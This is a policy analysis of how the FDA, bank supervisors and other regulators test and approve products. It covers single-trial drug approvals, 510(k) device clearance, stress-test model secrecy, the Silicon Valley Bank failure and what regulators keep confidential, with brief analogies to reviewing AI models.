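This is the chance that a useless drug will pass. The share of passing drugs that are useless matters more to patients, and it also depends on how many useless drugs go into trials. The table shows this for 1,000 hypothetical drugs, assuming that an effective drug passes its trial 90% of the time.

| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Effective drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of all that pass |
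|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.08% |
| 100 of 1,000 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 of 1,000 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

If half the candidate drugs work, one trial keeps out most of the useless ones, and a second trial would block 45 effective drugs to stop about 12 useless ones. If only a tenth work, a fifth of the drugs approved on one trial would be useless.

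The calculation assumes that the two trials' errors are independent, as it did for the two computer channels in an aircraft. If both trials compare the drug with an outdated treatment, or let patients guess what they are taking, the same flaw can produce two false successes. A company that ran five trials of a useless drug would also have about a 1 in 170 chance of at least two successes, and could show the FDA only those. The two-trial standard therefore depends on the requirement to report failed studies.

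Makena, an injection intended to prevent premature birth, illustrates the risk of relying on one trial. The FDA approved it in 2011, based mainly on a single trial, and required another to confirm the benefit. The second trial was much larger and found no benefit. The FDA withdrew the approval in 2023.

### Has the FDA moved to one trial?

The FDA now commonly approves drugs on the basis of one pivotal trial, but it is less clear whether this is its official default. Congress confirmed in 1997 that the agency could accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from similar drugs. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 did so with one pivotal trial, according to an analysis cited by BioPharma Dive.

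In February 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics centre, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial would be the default. They argued that the two-trial standard suited a time when companies tested substances without understanding them, but that developers now usually know how a drug is supposed to work and can measure whether it works that way in the body. They cited imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts. Its effect later showed up in national death rates.

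Prasad and Makary also expected a single trial to save companies money and years of work. They thought reviewers could examine one trial more carefully, and pointed out that two badly designed trials may only give false reassurance. The FDA could still ask for a second trial if, for example, a drug's mechanism was unclear or the first trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome.

Their biological argument is, in effect, that most drugs now belong in the upper half of the table. This is convincing for a drug like imatinib, but less so in fields where researchers don't know exactly how treatments work. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies expected psychiatry, where this is often the case, to be one of the fields that benefit. The exception for unclear mechanisms could cover such drugs, but analysts at the bank RBC called the FDA's use of its discretion "a key unknown", according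 to BioSpace's *It's Official*. In the same article, Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said the policy appeared to undermine the FDA's commitment to patients.

Former senior officials objected to the way the FDA made the change in Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Both officials who wrote the announcement had left the agency by the end of May. In June the FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, which explains how companies can rely on one trial with confirmatory evidence.

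Lawyers disagree about whether the draft makes one trial the default. Latham & Watkins, in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), read it as doing so. Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), thought the FDA might have to justify any demand for a second. The analysis on Mondaq found no explicit default and expected individual review divisions to keep a lot of discretion. The draft follows the same statistical logic as the table. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA warns in it that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial.

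In July, Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman, complained in a statement on the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) website that FDA leaders had been announcing major policies in journal articles, press releases and podcasts, so researchers could not tell what was official. Kyle Diamantas, then the acting commissioner, wrote to her that the FDA lists its policies in its guidance database. According to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, he also disowned earlier journal articles by the former leaders, though those he named concerned other subjects. BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) noted that the FDA had not released this letter either.

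Comments on the draft guidance closed on 22 September 2026, and even final guidance would not bind the FDA. Meanwhile, companies have to choose whether to run one trial or two for drugs that the FDA may not decide on for several years.

### Devices that resemble older devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most of the lowest-risk devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. The riskiest, such as artificial heart valves, generally need premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which usually requires a clinical trial.

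Many devices of intermediate risk take a shorter route named after section 510(k) of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If the new device's technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different kinds of safety question. The FDA publishes a database of cleared devices, so manufacturers can look up a predicate before they start. In a 1996 case, the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

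The weakness is that a device can inherit its clearance from a long chain of predicates, some of which nobody ever tested thoroughly. Suppose each generation performs 2% worse than the one before, and reviewers consider each difference too small to matter. After ten generations, the device would be about 18% worse than the original. A predicate can also turn out to be unsafe after newer devices have been cleared by comparison with it.

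DePuy's ASR XL metal hip reached the American market in 2005 without a clinical trial, through the FDA's 510(k) process, which relies on comparison with older devices. The company recalled it in 2010, when data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that 510(k) could not establish safety and effectiveness as long as it relied on that comparison. It recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it. The shorter route makes sense for a slightly improved thermometer, since a full trial would add cost and doctors would learn very little from it.

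### Approving updates in advance

Software raises a further difficulty because its makers keep changing it. For example, the manufacturer of an AI system that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans may want to retrain it every few months. Under the ordinary rules, any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission.

Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. For the stroke detector, the plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided that the updated version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a set of scans not used in its training. The manufacturer can then release each version that passes without a new submission.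 It would need a new submission to make the system look for tumours, which the plan doesn't cover.

The arrangement gives the manufacturer a clear rule for future products, but it covers only changes the manufacturer can describe beforehand. A frontier model is harder to fit into such a plan because it has no single intended use, and retraining may give it abilities its developer did not expect.

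### What outsiders can see

The FDA publishes much more about the drugs it approves than about those it rejects.

| Subject | Usually public | Usually confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Laws, regulations and guidance | Advice to individual companies |
| Trials under way | A registered summary of most trials after phase 1 | The full application to test the drug in people |
| Approved drugs | The label and the FDA's medical and statistical reviews | Manufacturing methods and patients' records |
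| Rejected drugs | The company's announcement, if it makes one, and since 2025 some redacted letters | Most of the FDA's reviews |

The FDA's reviews of approved drugs let outsiders check its reasoning. For example, *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* used them to study the trials behind new drugs over two decades. However, *Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project* mentions that documents can be posted late and are generally unavailable for drugs approved before 1997.

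The public long had to rely on companies for information about rejected drugs. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, and his co-authors compared companies' announcements with the FDA's confidential letters. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) reports that the study used 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, 48 for conventional drugs and 13 for biologics. Lurie and his co-authors found the matching press releases through company websites, search engines and securities filings, then checked which of the FDA's statements each release contained.

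The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the release covered none of the FDA's statements. Altogether, the releases covered 93 of 687 statements, or 14%. The FDA had called for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and companies disclosed this for 19 of them. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the corresponding releases mentioned this.

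A short press release was unlikely to repeat every complaint about labelling or manufacturing, but lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out deaths. Lurie described the releases as typically accurate but incomplete, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2015). Chahal and colleagues, who also worked at the FDA, later found even less disclosure at the earlier stage, when the agency refuses to review an application. Companies announced 16% of those refusals and disclosed 5% of the reasons.

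### Publishing the rejection letters

In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 complete response letters and called it "radical transparency". All concerned drugs it had since approved, and most were already public, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*. In a bigger change that September, the FDA published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly. It said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but keep company names.

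Investors welcomed the letters. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen said they made companies more accountable, especially small ones with inexperienced managers. But in April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing them. It complained mainly that the letters exposed commercially sensitive information, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters* (2026). The company wanted the FDA to warn manufacturers before publishing a letter and give them ten days to object.

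The objection has some force because FDA regulations treat even the existence of an undisclosed application as confidential, and some companies had never announced theirs. In BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026), Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, says the agency had earlier considered letting companies review the redactions but lacked the staff. The 2025 policy went ahead without that review.

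The FDA paused publication of its drug rejection letters in April 2026, then posted 14 on 10 July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*, 2026). It has proposed a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and has asked Congress for explicit authority to publish the letters. Liu reported in November that publication seemed to have stopped again (*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026). The decision on whether to resume may now fall to the agency's third leader in a year, since Gardner reported another change of leadership on 1 December (*Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, 2026).

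The European Medicines Agency has gone further. It publishes assessment reports on drugs it has refused, and in 2016 it began publishing the detailed clinical reports that companies submit, including some for unsuccessful applications. Companies propose redactions and the agency decides whether to accept them, much as the American petitioner wanted. This takes a lot of work, and the agency suspended most publication in 2018 while it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It began to restart publication only in 2023.

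Canada has been less open about failed applications. *New drug submissions in Canada* covers 272 new drugs that the regulator considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022, 15 of which were not approved. In 11 of those cases, the company withdrew its application after the regulator found deficiencies in its data, but the regulator generally published few or no details of the deficiencies.

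### What does delay cost?

While the FDA waits for evidence, patients go without drugs that might help them. If it approves a drug too early, patients may take something that harms them or does nothing. The victims of a bad approval are easier to identify than the victims of a delay, which gives officials a reason to be too cautious.

Thalidomide is the classic case for caution. The sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve it in 1960 and 1961 because she did not think its maker had shown it was safe. Few American children were affected. The disaster led Congress to pass the 1962 law that requires proof of effectiveness.

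That law also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably reducing the share that didn't work. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries.

The evidence about the speed of reviews is better. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money, and reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years. That figure leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on the market, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that faster reviews did more good than harm.

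Vioxx shows how large that harm can be. The FDA approved the painkiller in 1999 after a six-month priority review, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A few more months of review might not have prevented this, because the clearest evidence came from trials that finished after approval.

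Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, a rule that released an AI model whenever time ran out could put reviewers under similar pressure.

How strict the approval standard should be depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. For advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated that regulators should accept a false-positive rate of more than 20% instead of the usual 2.5%. A healthy person who takes a drug to prevent a mild illness has much less to gain from accepting that risk.

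In June 2025 the FDA started a voucher programme to review drugs of national priority within one or two months. A council of political appointees oversaw the reviews. By November 2026 the agency had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers but had quietly shelved the programme, according to a Reuters report described in BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* (2026). The FDA said work on the programme was continuing. Compass Pathways, which holds a voucher for a psilocybin treatment for depression, had completed its application three days before the report appeared. The company had expected a review of one or two months but may now have to wait up to a year.

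## How do financial regulators test banks?

A bank can usually offer a new loan or credit card without asking a regulator to approve it. Aviation and drug regulators do much of their work before a product reaches the public, but bank supervisors mostly watch the firm itself, for as long as it stays in business. Supervisors normally examine a bank every 12 months, but small banks in good condition can go 18 months between examinations. In 2026 Congress doubled the size limit for this longer cycle to $6 billion in assets, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026). Teams of examiners work on the largest banks all year. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank and a bank regulator, also runs an annual stress test to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession.

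### Where firms need permission first

Anyone who wants to open a bank needs a charter from the Comptroller of the Currency or a state. Nearly every new bank also needs deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays customers if a bank fails. Under a new timetable announced in August 2026, the FDIC aims to give conditional approval within 120 days of receiving a satisfactory insurance application and final approval within the following 12 months (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*). Just before the bank opens, the FDIC checks that the founders have met all its conditions.

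Large banks may also need permission to use their own risk models. A bank that must set aside money against trading losses has an incentive to underestimate them, so regulators approve the model and then keep checking it. In the long-standing version of this check, the bank estimates a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. With an accurate model, losses would exceed the estimate on an average of 2.5 days out of 250. If they exceed it on five or more days, regulators raise the multiplier that turns the estimate into a capital requirement, which starts at 3 and reaches 4 at ten days. The rules for this check are public, although the bank's model stays private.

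A company that wants to sell shares to the public generally has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff check whether the company has told investors what they need to know, but don't judge whether the shares are a good investment. A company with no profits and a doubtful plan can register if it discloses both. Some states have gone further and judged the merits of the investment. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying Apple's first public shares because it considered them too risky.

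### How the stress test works

The Federal Reserve tests banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, including the American holding companies of foreign banks, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). The smaller of these groups generally take the test every other year. Thirty-two banks took it in 2026.

The Fed first publishes a scenario, which is a hypothetical recession, not a forecast. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by almost 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Each bank gives the Fed detailed data on its loans, investments and income.

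The Fed then puts the data through its own models, so that a bank can't improve its result by making hopeful predictions. For many kinds of loan, the calculation is

expected loss = chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed

Suppose a bank has lent $20 billion against office buildings. If the Fed's model predicts that 10% of these loans will default in the scenario and that the bank will lose 40% of each defaulted loan, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.40 × $20 billion, or $800 million. Other models estimate trading losses and the income the bank would still earn.

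Finally, the Fed calculates what would happen to the bank's capital over nine quarters. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators divide it by the bank's assets, weighted by risk so that a business loan counts for more than a government bond. A bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12%. If it lost $7 billion in the scenario but earned $4.2 billion, its capital would fall to $9.2 billion and its ratio to 9.2%, ignoring tax and any change in its assets.

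The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) estimates that the 32 banks tested would together lose $708 billion in the test scenario, and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. Every bank stayed above the minimum. The results alone don't show whether this is because American banks are strong or because the scenario was too mild.

### From projected losses to a capital requirement

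The test does more than sort banks into passes and failures. Since 2020 the Fed has used the results to calculate a stress capital buffer for each bank, which is extra capital it should hold on top of the legal minimum:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + planned dividends)

The dividends are four quarters of planned payments to ordinary shareholders, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If the imaginary bank plans to pay $400 million, or 0.4%, its buffer is

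12.0% − 9.2% + 0.4% = 3.2%

That is above the 2.5% floor, so the bank's buffer is 3.2%. The bank adds this to the basic minimum of 4.5%, for a total of 7.7%. The largest banks add a further surcharge. A safer bank whose ratio fell by only one point would get 1.4% from the same calculation, so its buffer would be set at the 2.5% floor.

The imaginary bank has a capital ratio of 12% and needs 7.7%, so it can continue as usual. If its actual ratio dropped below 7.7%, Fed rules would automatically limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, and the limits would tighten as the ratio fell further.

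The Fed used to have more discretion. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan to pay shareholders more because of weaknesses in how the bank planned for losses, even though Citigroup had enough capital in the scenario. The buffer made the consequences of the test more predictable, because banks knew how the Fed would turn a lowest ratio of 9.2% into a requirement. But they still couldn't reproduce that ratio, the most important number in the formula, because they didn't know exactly how the Fed calculated it.

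### Should the Fed publish its models?

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models Used* (2019) gives the Fed's reasons for withholding its full stress-test models. Banks could change their business to get a better result without becoming safer. If many of them moved into the assets that produced better results in the models, they would all be vulnerable to the same shock. Banks might also copy the Fed's models instead of developing their own ways to find risks, creating what the Fed called a "model monoculture".

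For example, suppose the Fed's model predicts losses on office loans from the size of the loan and the value of the building, but ignores how many tenants the building has. A bank that knew this could make more loans against single-tenant buildings, because those loans are riskier and pay higher interest. The Fed would still predict a 6% loss on $10 billion of these loans, or $600 million. In a real recession the bank might lose 10%, or $1 billion. The bank's stress test result could even improve, because the Fed would count the extra interest as income.

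Keeping the Fed's models secret can also discourage useful lending, because a bank that can't predict its result may hold back for fear of a bad one. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, 2023) analyses this trade-off. In 2019 the Fed compromised by publishing more of its equations and variables, predicted loss rates for groups of similar loans, and sample portfolios of imaginary loans with their projected losses. A bank could then estimate how the Fed would treat a typical mortgage, but it couldn't fully recalculate its own result.

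#### The lawsuit

Banks were not satisfied, and on 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, sued the Fed in Ohio together with the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio trade groups. They complained that the Fed's models, "adopted in secret", produced unexplained swings in the amount of capital banks needed, Banking Dive reported. A bank whose buffer might rise by a percentage point next year has to keep spare capital in case it does. For the imaginary bank, that is $1 billion it could otherwise use to support loans or return to shareholders. The groups wanted the Fed to put its models and scenarios out for public comment, as American agencies generally must with new rules.

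The day before the lawsuit, the Fed cited developments in administrative law and said it would seek comment on major changes to the test. In 2025 both sides asked the court to pause the case while the Fed wrote new rules, and the judge agreed, according to Banking Dive.

On 24 October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish all its models, along with changes to them and to the way it designs scenarios. It also released the draft 2026 scenarios for comment. It would invite comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). A bank that read a draft scenario in October could rearrange its portfolio before the Fed took its data on 31 December, so the Fed planned to use data from 30 September instead (Federal Reserve, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, 2025). The earlier date can't stop banks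 from adapting to the models, because the models stay much the same from year to year and banks have plenty of time to adjust.

#### The governors disagree

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the case for disclosing the stress test models. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Bowman (2025) presented the proposals as fulfilling the Fed's promise to seek public comment on every model that determines a bank's hypothetical losses and revenues. Governor Christopher Waller argued that openness would give people confidence in the test's fairness and help the Fed improve its models (Federal Reserve, 2025). Governor Stephen Miran said the test had been "obscure since inception" and had never faced the scrutiny that public comment would bring, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

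Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, voted against the proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that the Fed would choose less conservative models and that banks would game them, so the test would offer only "illusory comfort". He also expected the test to ossify because the Fed would find it harder to update as new risks appeared. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar objection to a related plan to smooth the results. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said, as quoted in Banking Dive. In the same article, Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute replied to Barr that his approach was poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

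The disagreement depends partly on who finds a model's flaws and what they do about them. The office-loan model in the example would be wrong whether or not the Fed published it. Publication would let an economist notice the missing tenants and tell the Fed, but it would also let a bank notice and exploit the flaw. Banks have the most staff and the strongest financial reasons to study the models. They are likely to report mistakes that make their requirements too high, but have little reason to report those that make them too low. Public comment will therefore improve the models more reliably if independent researchers take part and the Fed looks for errors in both directions.

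Trade groups told the Fed that its new framework still gave the Fed "inordinate discretion" and didn't require it to explain its choices sufficiently from year to year, according to SIFMA's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency*.

#### The rules since September 2026

In February 2026 the Fed kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could consider public comments before calculating new ones (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 2026 test went ahead, mostly with the previous year's models, but it didn't change the capital banks had to hold. Barr (2026), who had worried about stagnation, objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that this froze the buffers at outdated levels. One transitional year is limited evidence that the test will stagnate permanently, but it does show that consultation takes time, and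 a bank's risks can change while the Fed reads comments.

On 30 September 2026 the Fed approved the final stress test rules by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They largely follow the proposals, and the Fed will consult the public every year. It has settled which models it will use in 2027. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the bigger loss. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two most recent results. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reported that Barr dissented again and warned that the test would lose credibility and no longer effectively measure whether the largest banks had enough capital.

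The Fed expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half, without materially changing the total. Averaging alone could produce that reduction. Suppose the imaginary bank's ratio falls by 2.8 points in the test for two years running and then by 3.8 points in the third, while its dividends stay the same. Under the old method, its buffer would rise by a full point, from 3.2% to 4.2%. With averaging, the fall that counts in the third year is (2.8 + 3.8) ÷ 2, or 3.3 points, so the buffer rises by only half a point, to 3.7%. The Fed could have dealt with much of the complaint about volatility by averaging the results and keeping the models secret, though not with the complaint that banks couldn't see or challenge the models. Averaging also means that if a bank suddenly takes more risk, its requirement reflects only half the increase in the first year.

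The trade groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). CFi.CN's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026) reported that they were satisfied the Fed would disclose its models' factors, equations, variables and coefficients before the test. They still want the Fed to improve how the models predict income from credit cards, investment banking and wealth management. Nobody yet knows how much banks will game the published models, because the Fed will first use them to set buffers in 2027.

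### What examiners tell a bank in private

The stress test covers a few dozen banks and one kind of danger. Examiners look at everything else, from a bank's loan files to the competence of its managers. They give most banks a rating called CAMELS, named after its six parts.

| Component | What examiners judge |
|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Whether the bank could absorb its losses |
| Asset quality | Whether borrowers are likely to repay |
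| Management | Whether directors and managers understand and control the bank's risks |
| Earnings | Whether the bank makes enough money, and from reliable sources |
| Liquidity | Whether it could pay depositors who wanted their money back |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How much changes in interest rates or prices would hurt it |

Examiners score each part from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give an overall score that isn't simply an average of the six. A bad score can raise the bank's insurance costs, block a merger or bring examiners back sooner. The Fed uses a different rating for the holding companies of the largest banks, based on their capital, liquidity and governance.

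Regulators publish the criteria, but many are standards in the legal sense. For instance, they describe good management in general terms and leave examiners to decide whether a particular bank has it. Examiners tell the bank what to fix in written findings called "matters requiring attention". If the bank doesn't fix them, the regulator can make a private agreement with it or issue a public, legally binding order.

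The ratings and most findings are confidential supervisory information. They legally belong to the regulator, so the bank can't publish them without permission, even if they are good. It may show them to its own directors and employees, and to some outside advisers under certain conditions. Drug companies, by contrast, can publish the rejection letters they receive from the FDA.

Regulators have two main reasons for this secrecy. If depositors learned that a bank had a score of 4, they might all withdraw their money and cause the failure that examiners were trying to prevent. Banks may also speak more openly to examiners if they know that competitors and investors won't read what they said. But the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether examiners treat similar banks alike or act on the problems they find. A bank can appeal a rating within the agency, but it may be reluctant to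 challenge people who will examine it again next year.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, in what was then the second-largest bank failure in American history. SVB mainly served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds that paid low, fixed interest.

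When interest rates rise, such bonds lose value because investors can get better returns elsewhere. The approximate loss is

percentage loss ≈ duration × rise in interest rates

Duration measures, in years, how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. If rates rise by three percentage points, a portfolio with a duration of six years loses about 18% of its value. At the end of 2022, SVB had about $91 billion of bonds that it intended to keep until they matured. Their market value had fallen by about $15 billion, almost as much as SVB's equity of $16 billion. Accounting rules let SVB leave these losses out of its capital as long as it didn't plan to sell the bonds.

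The plan worked only if depositors stayed. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling other bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion on the day the bank closed.

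#### The test SVB did not take

SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but it never took the Fed's stress test. Congress had relaxed the law in 2018, and the Fed loosened its own rules the following year. Because of the transition periods and the two-year cycle for smaller banking groups, SVB's first test was not due until 2024.

The Fed's stress test probably wouldn't have revealed SVB's problem anyway. In February 2022, a month before it began raising interest rates, the Fed published a scenario in which a severe recession kept short-term rates near zero. Rates also fell to near zero in the main scenario for 2023. Low rates support the value of long-term bonds, so SVB's portfolio would have looked like a strength. Even a scenario with rising rates might not have revealed the problem, because the test measured losses of capital, and the capital rules didn't count losses on SVB's biggest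 group of bonds until it had to sell them. The Fed also didn't model a sudden run by depositors.

Keeping the models secret didn't fix this because the mistake was in the choice of scenario. Anyone could see that the scenario left out rising rates, but outsiders had no regular, formal way to ask for a different one. The new annual consultation lets them ask, although banks have little reason to request a scenario that would hurt them more. In 2024 the Fed separately examined how banks would cope with rising rates and more expensive deposits, but it didn't use those results to set capital requirements.

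#### What the examiners knew

Barr led the Fed's review of SVB's failure, which was published in April 2023 along with confidential examination material that the Fed doesn't usually release. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021 examiners issued six findings about how it prepared for withdrawals, but they still rated its liquidity as satisfactory. They downgraded its management rating in August 2022 and started work on a private enforcement agreement, but they still hadn't finished it when SVB collapsed more than seven months later.

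SVB had also repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk. In 2022 it responded by changing its model to assume that depositors would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds it held. SVB was gaming its own model, so this didn't depend on the Fed publishing its stress test models. Examiners issued a finding about SVB's interest-rate modelling in November 2022, after the bonds had already taken most of their eventual losses.

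The review blamed SVB's directors and managers first, for failing to manage its risks. It also concluded that supervisors hadn't understood how vulnerable SVB had become as it grew, and hadn't forced it to fix the problems they did find. According to the review, the looser rules and a policy change under the Fed's previous leadership had made supervisors slower to act.

Depositors couldn't see the examiners' findings, but they could have found the bond losses in SVB's published accounts. If the Fed had published its 2022 downgrade, customers might have pressed SVB to raise capital while it still could, or they might have started the run several months earlier. The examiners had the legal power to order changes without making their findings public, but they used it too slowly.

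Some people think the 31 findings show that examiners spent too much time on paperwork and procedures and too little on the bonds, but Barr thinks poor management was an important warning. In November 2025 he criticised efforts to give the management score less weight, because he thinks it ties the other scores together (Reg Report, *Fed’s Barr warns of ‘real dangers’ from weakened bank supervision*, 2025). By then the Fed had begun another review of the failure (PwC, *Our Take*, 2025). On 4 December 2026 federal regulators finalised changes to a key bank rating system as part of a wider effort to reduce the weight of nonfinancial concerns (Hill, *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks*, 2026).

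## What may a regulator keep secret, and from whom?

Aviation, drug and bank regulators all keep secrets, but from different people. The FAA withholds an airliner's drawings from rival manufacturers, and bank examiners withhold a bank's rating from its depositors. To judge whether a secret is justified, it helps to ask who could do harm with the information, and whether the regulator is keeping it from them or from someone else.

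### Four kinds of secret

A trade secret, such as a drug maker's manufacturing process, is valuable to a company because its competitors don't know it. The regulator keeps it from competitors, who could otherwise copy the process without paying for the research. The company already knows the secret and can agree to its release.

Examiners keep test items secret from the person or firm being tested. A learner driver who knew the test route in advance could practise only those streets. The Fed gave a similar reason for keeping its full stress-test models from banks. This kind of secrecy can be short, because an examiner can publish a question after using it and write a new one.

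Regulators have to keep security details, such as the amount of explosive that a baggage scanner might miss, out of public documents because attackers can read them too. A manufacturer can still receive these details if it can keep them secret. They have to stay secret until somebody fixes the weakness, which may take decades.

Examiners keep bank ratings secret from the market, mainly to prevent runs. That reason no longer applies once a bank has failed, and the Fed released its confidential findings on Silicon Valley Bank after it collapsed.

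A reason for one of these secrets doesn't justify another. The need to protect a drug maker's formula from competitors doesn't justify hiding the approval criteria from the drug maker, which already knows the formula and needs the criteria. Nor does the fear of bank runs justify secrecy about AI models. If half of a model's customers leave, the model doesn't become more dangerous for the rest, although the developer's investors may suffer. A cyber test may use an unrepaired software flaw, which is a good reason to hide the flaw from attackers but not to hide how long the review takes. De Mooy similarly would let the government classify specific technical findings, but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review.

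### Who knows what

The table shows who knows what at each of the five layers, for the three industries and for explosives detectors. "All" means the public, the firm and the regulator. "F + R" means only the firm and the regulator, and for detectors the firm also needs a security clearance.

| Layer | Aircraft | Drugs | Banks | Explosives detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All | All | All | All |
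| What the firm must show | All | All | All | General requirements: all. Pass marks: F + R |
| Accepted methods | Published methods: all. A company's own: F + R | Guidance: all. Individual advice: F + R | Stress-test models: all under the 2026 rules. Before that, full details: regulator only | Outline: all. Details: F + R |
| Exact test items | F + R | Summaries of most trials: all. Full plans: F + R | Stress-test scenario: all | F + R |
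| Results and reasons | Certificate: all. Test data: F + R | Approvals: all. Rejection letters: F + R, though some are now public | Stress-test results: all. Examiners' ratings: F + R | Certification: all. Test data: F + R |

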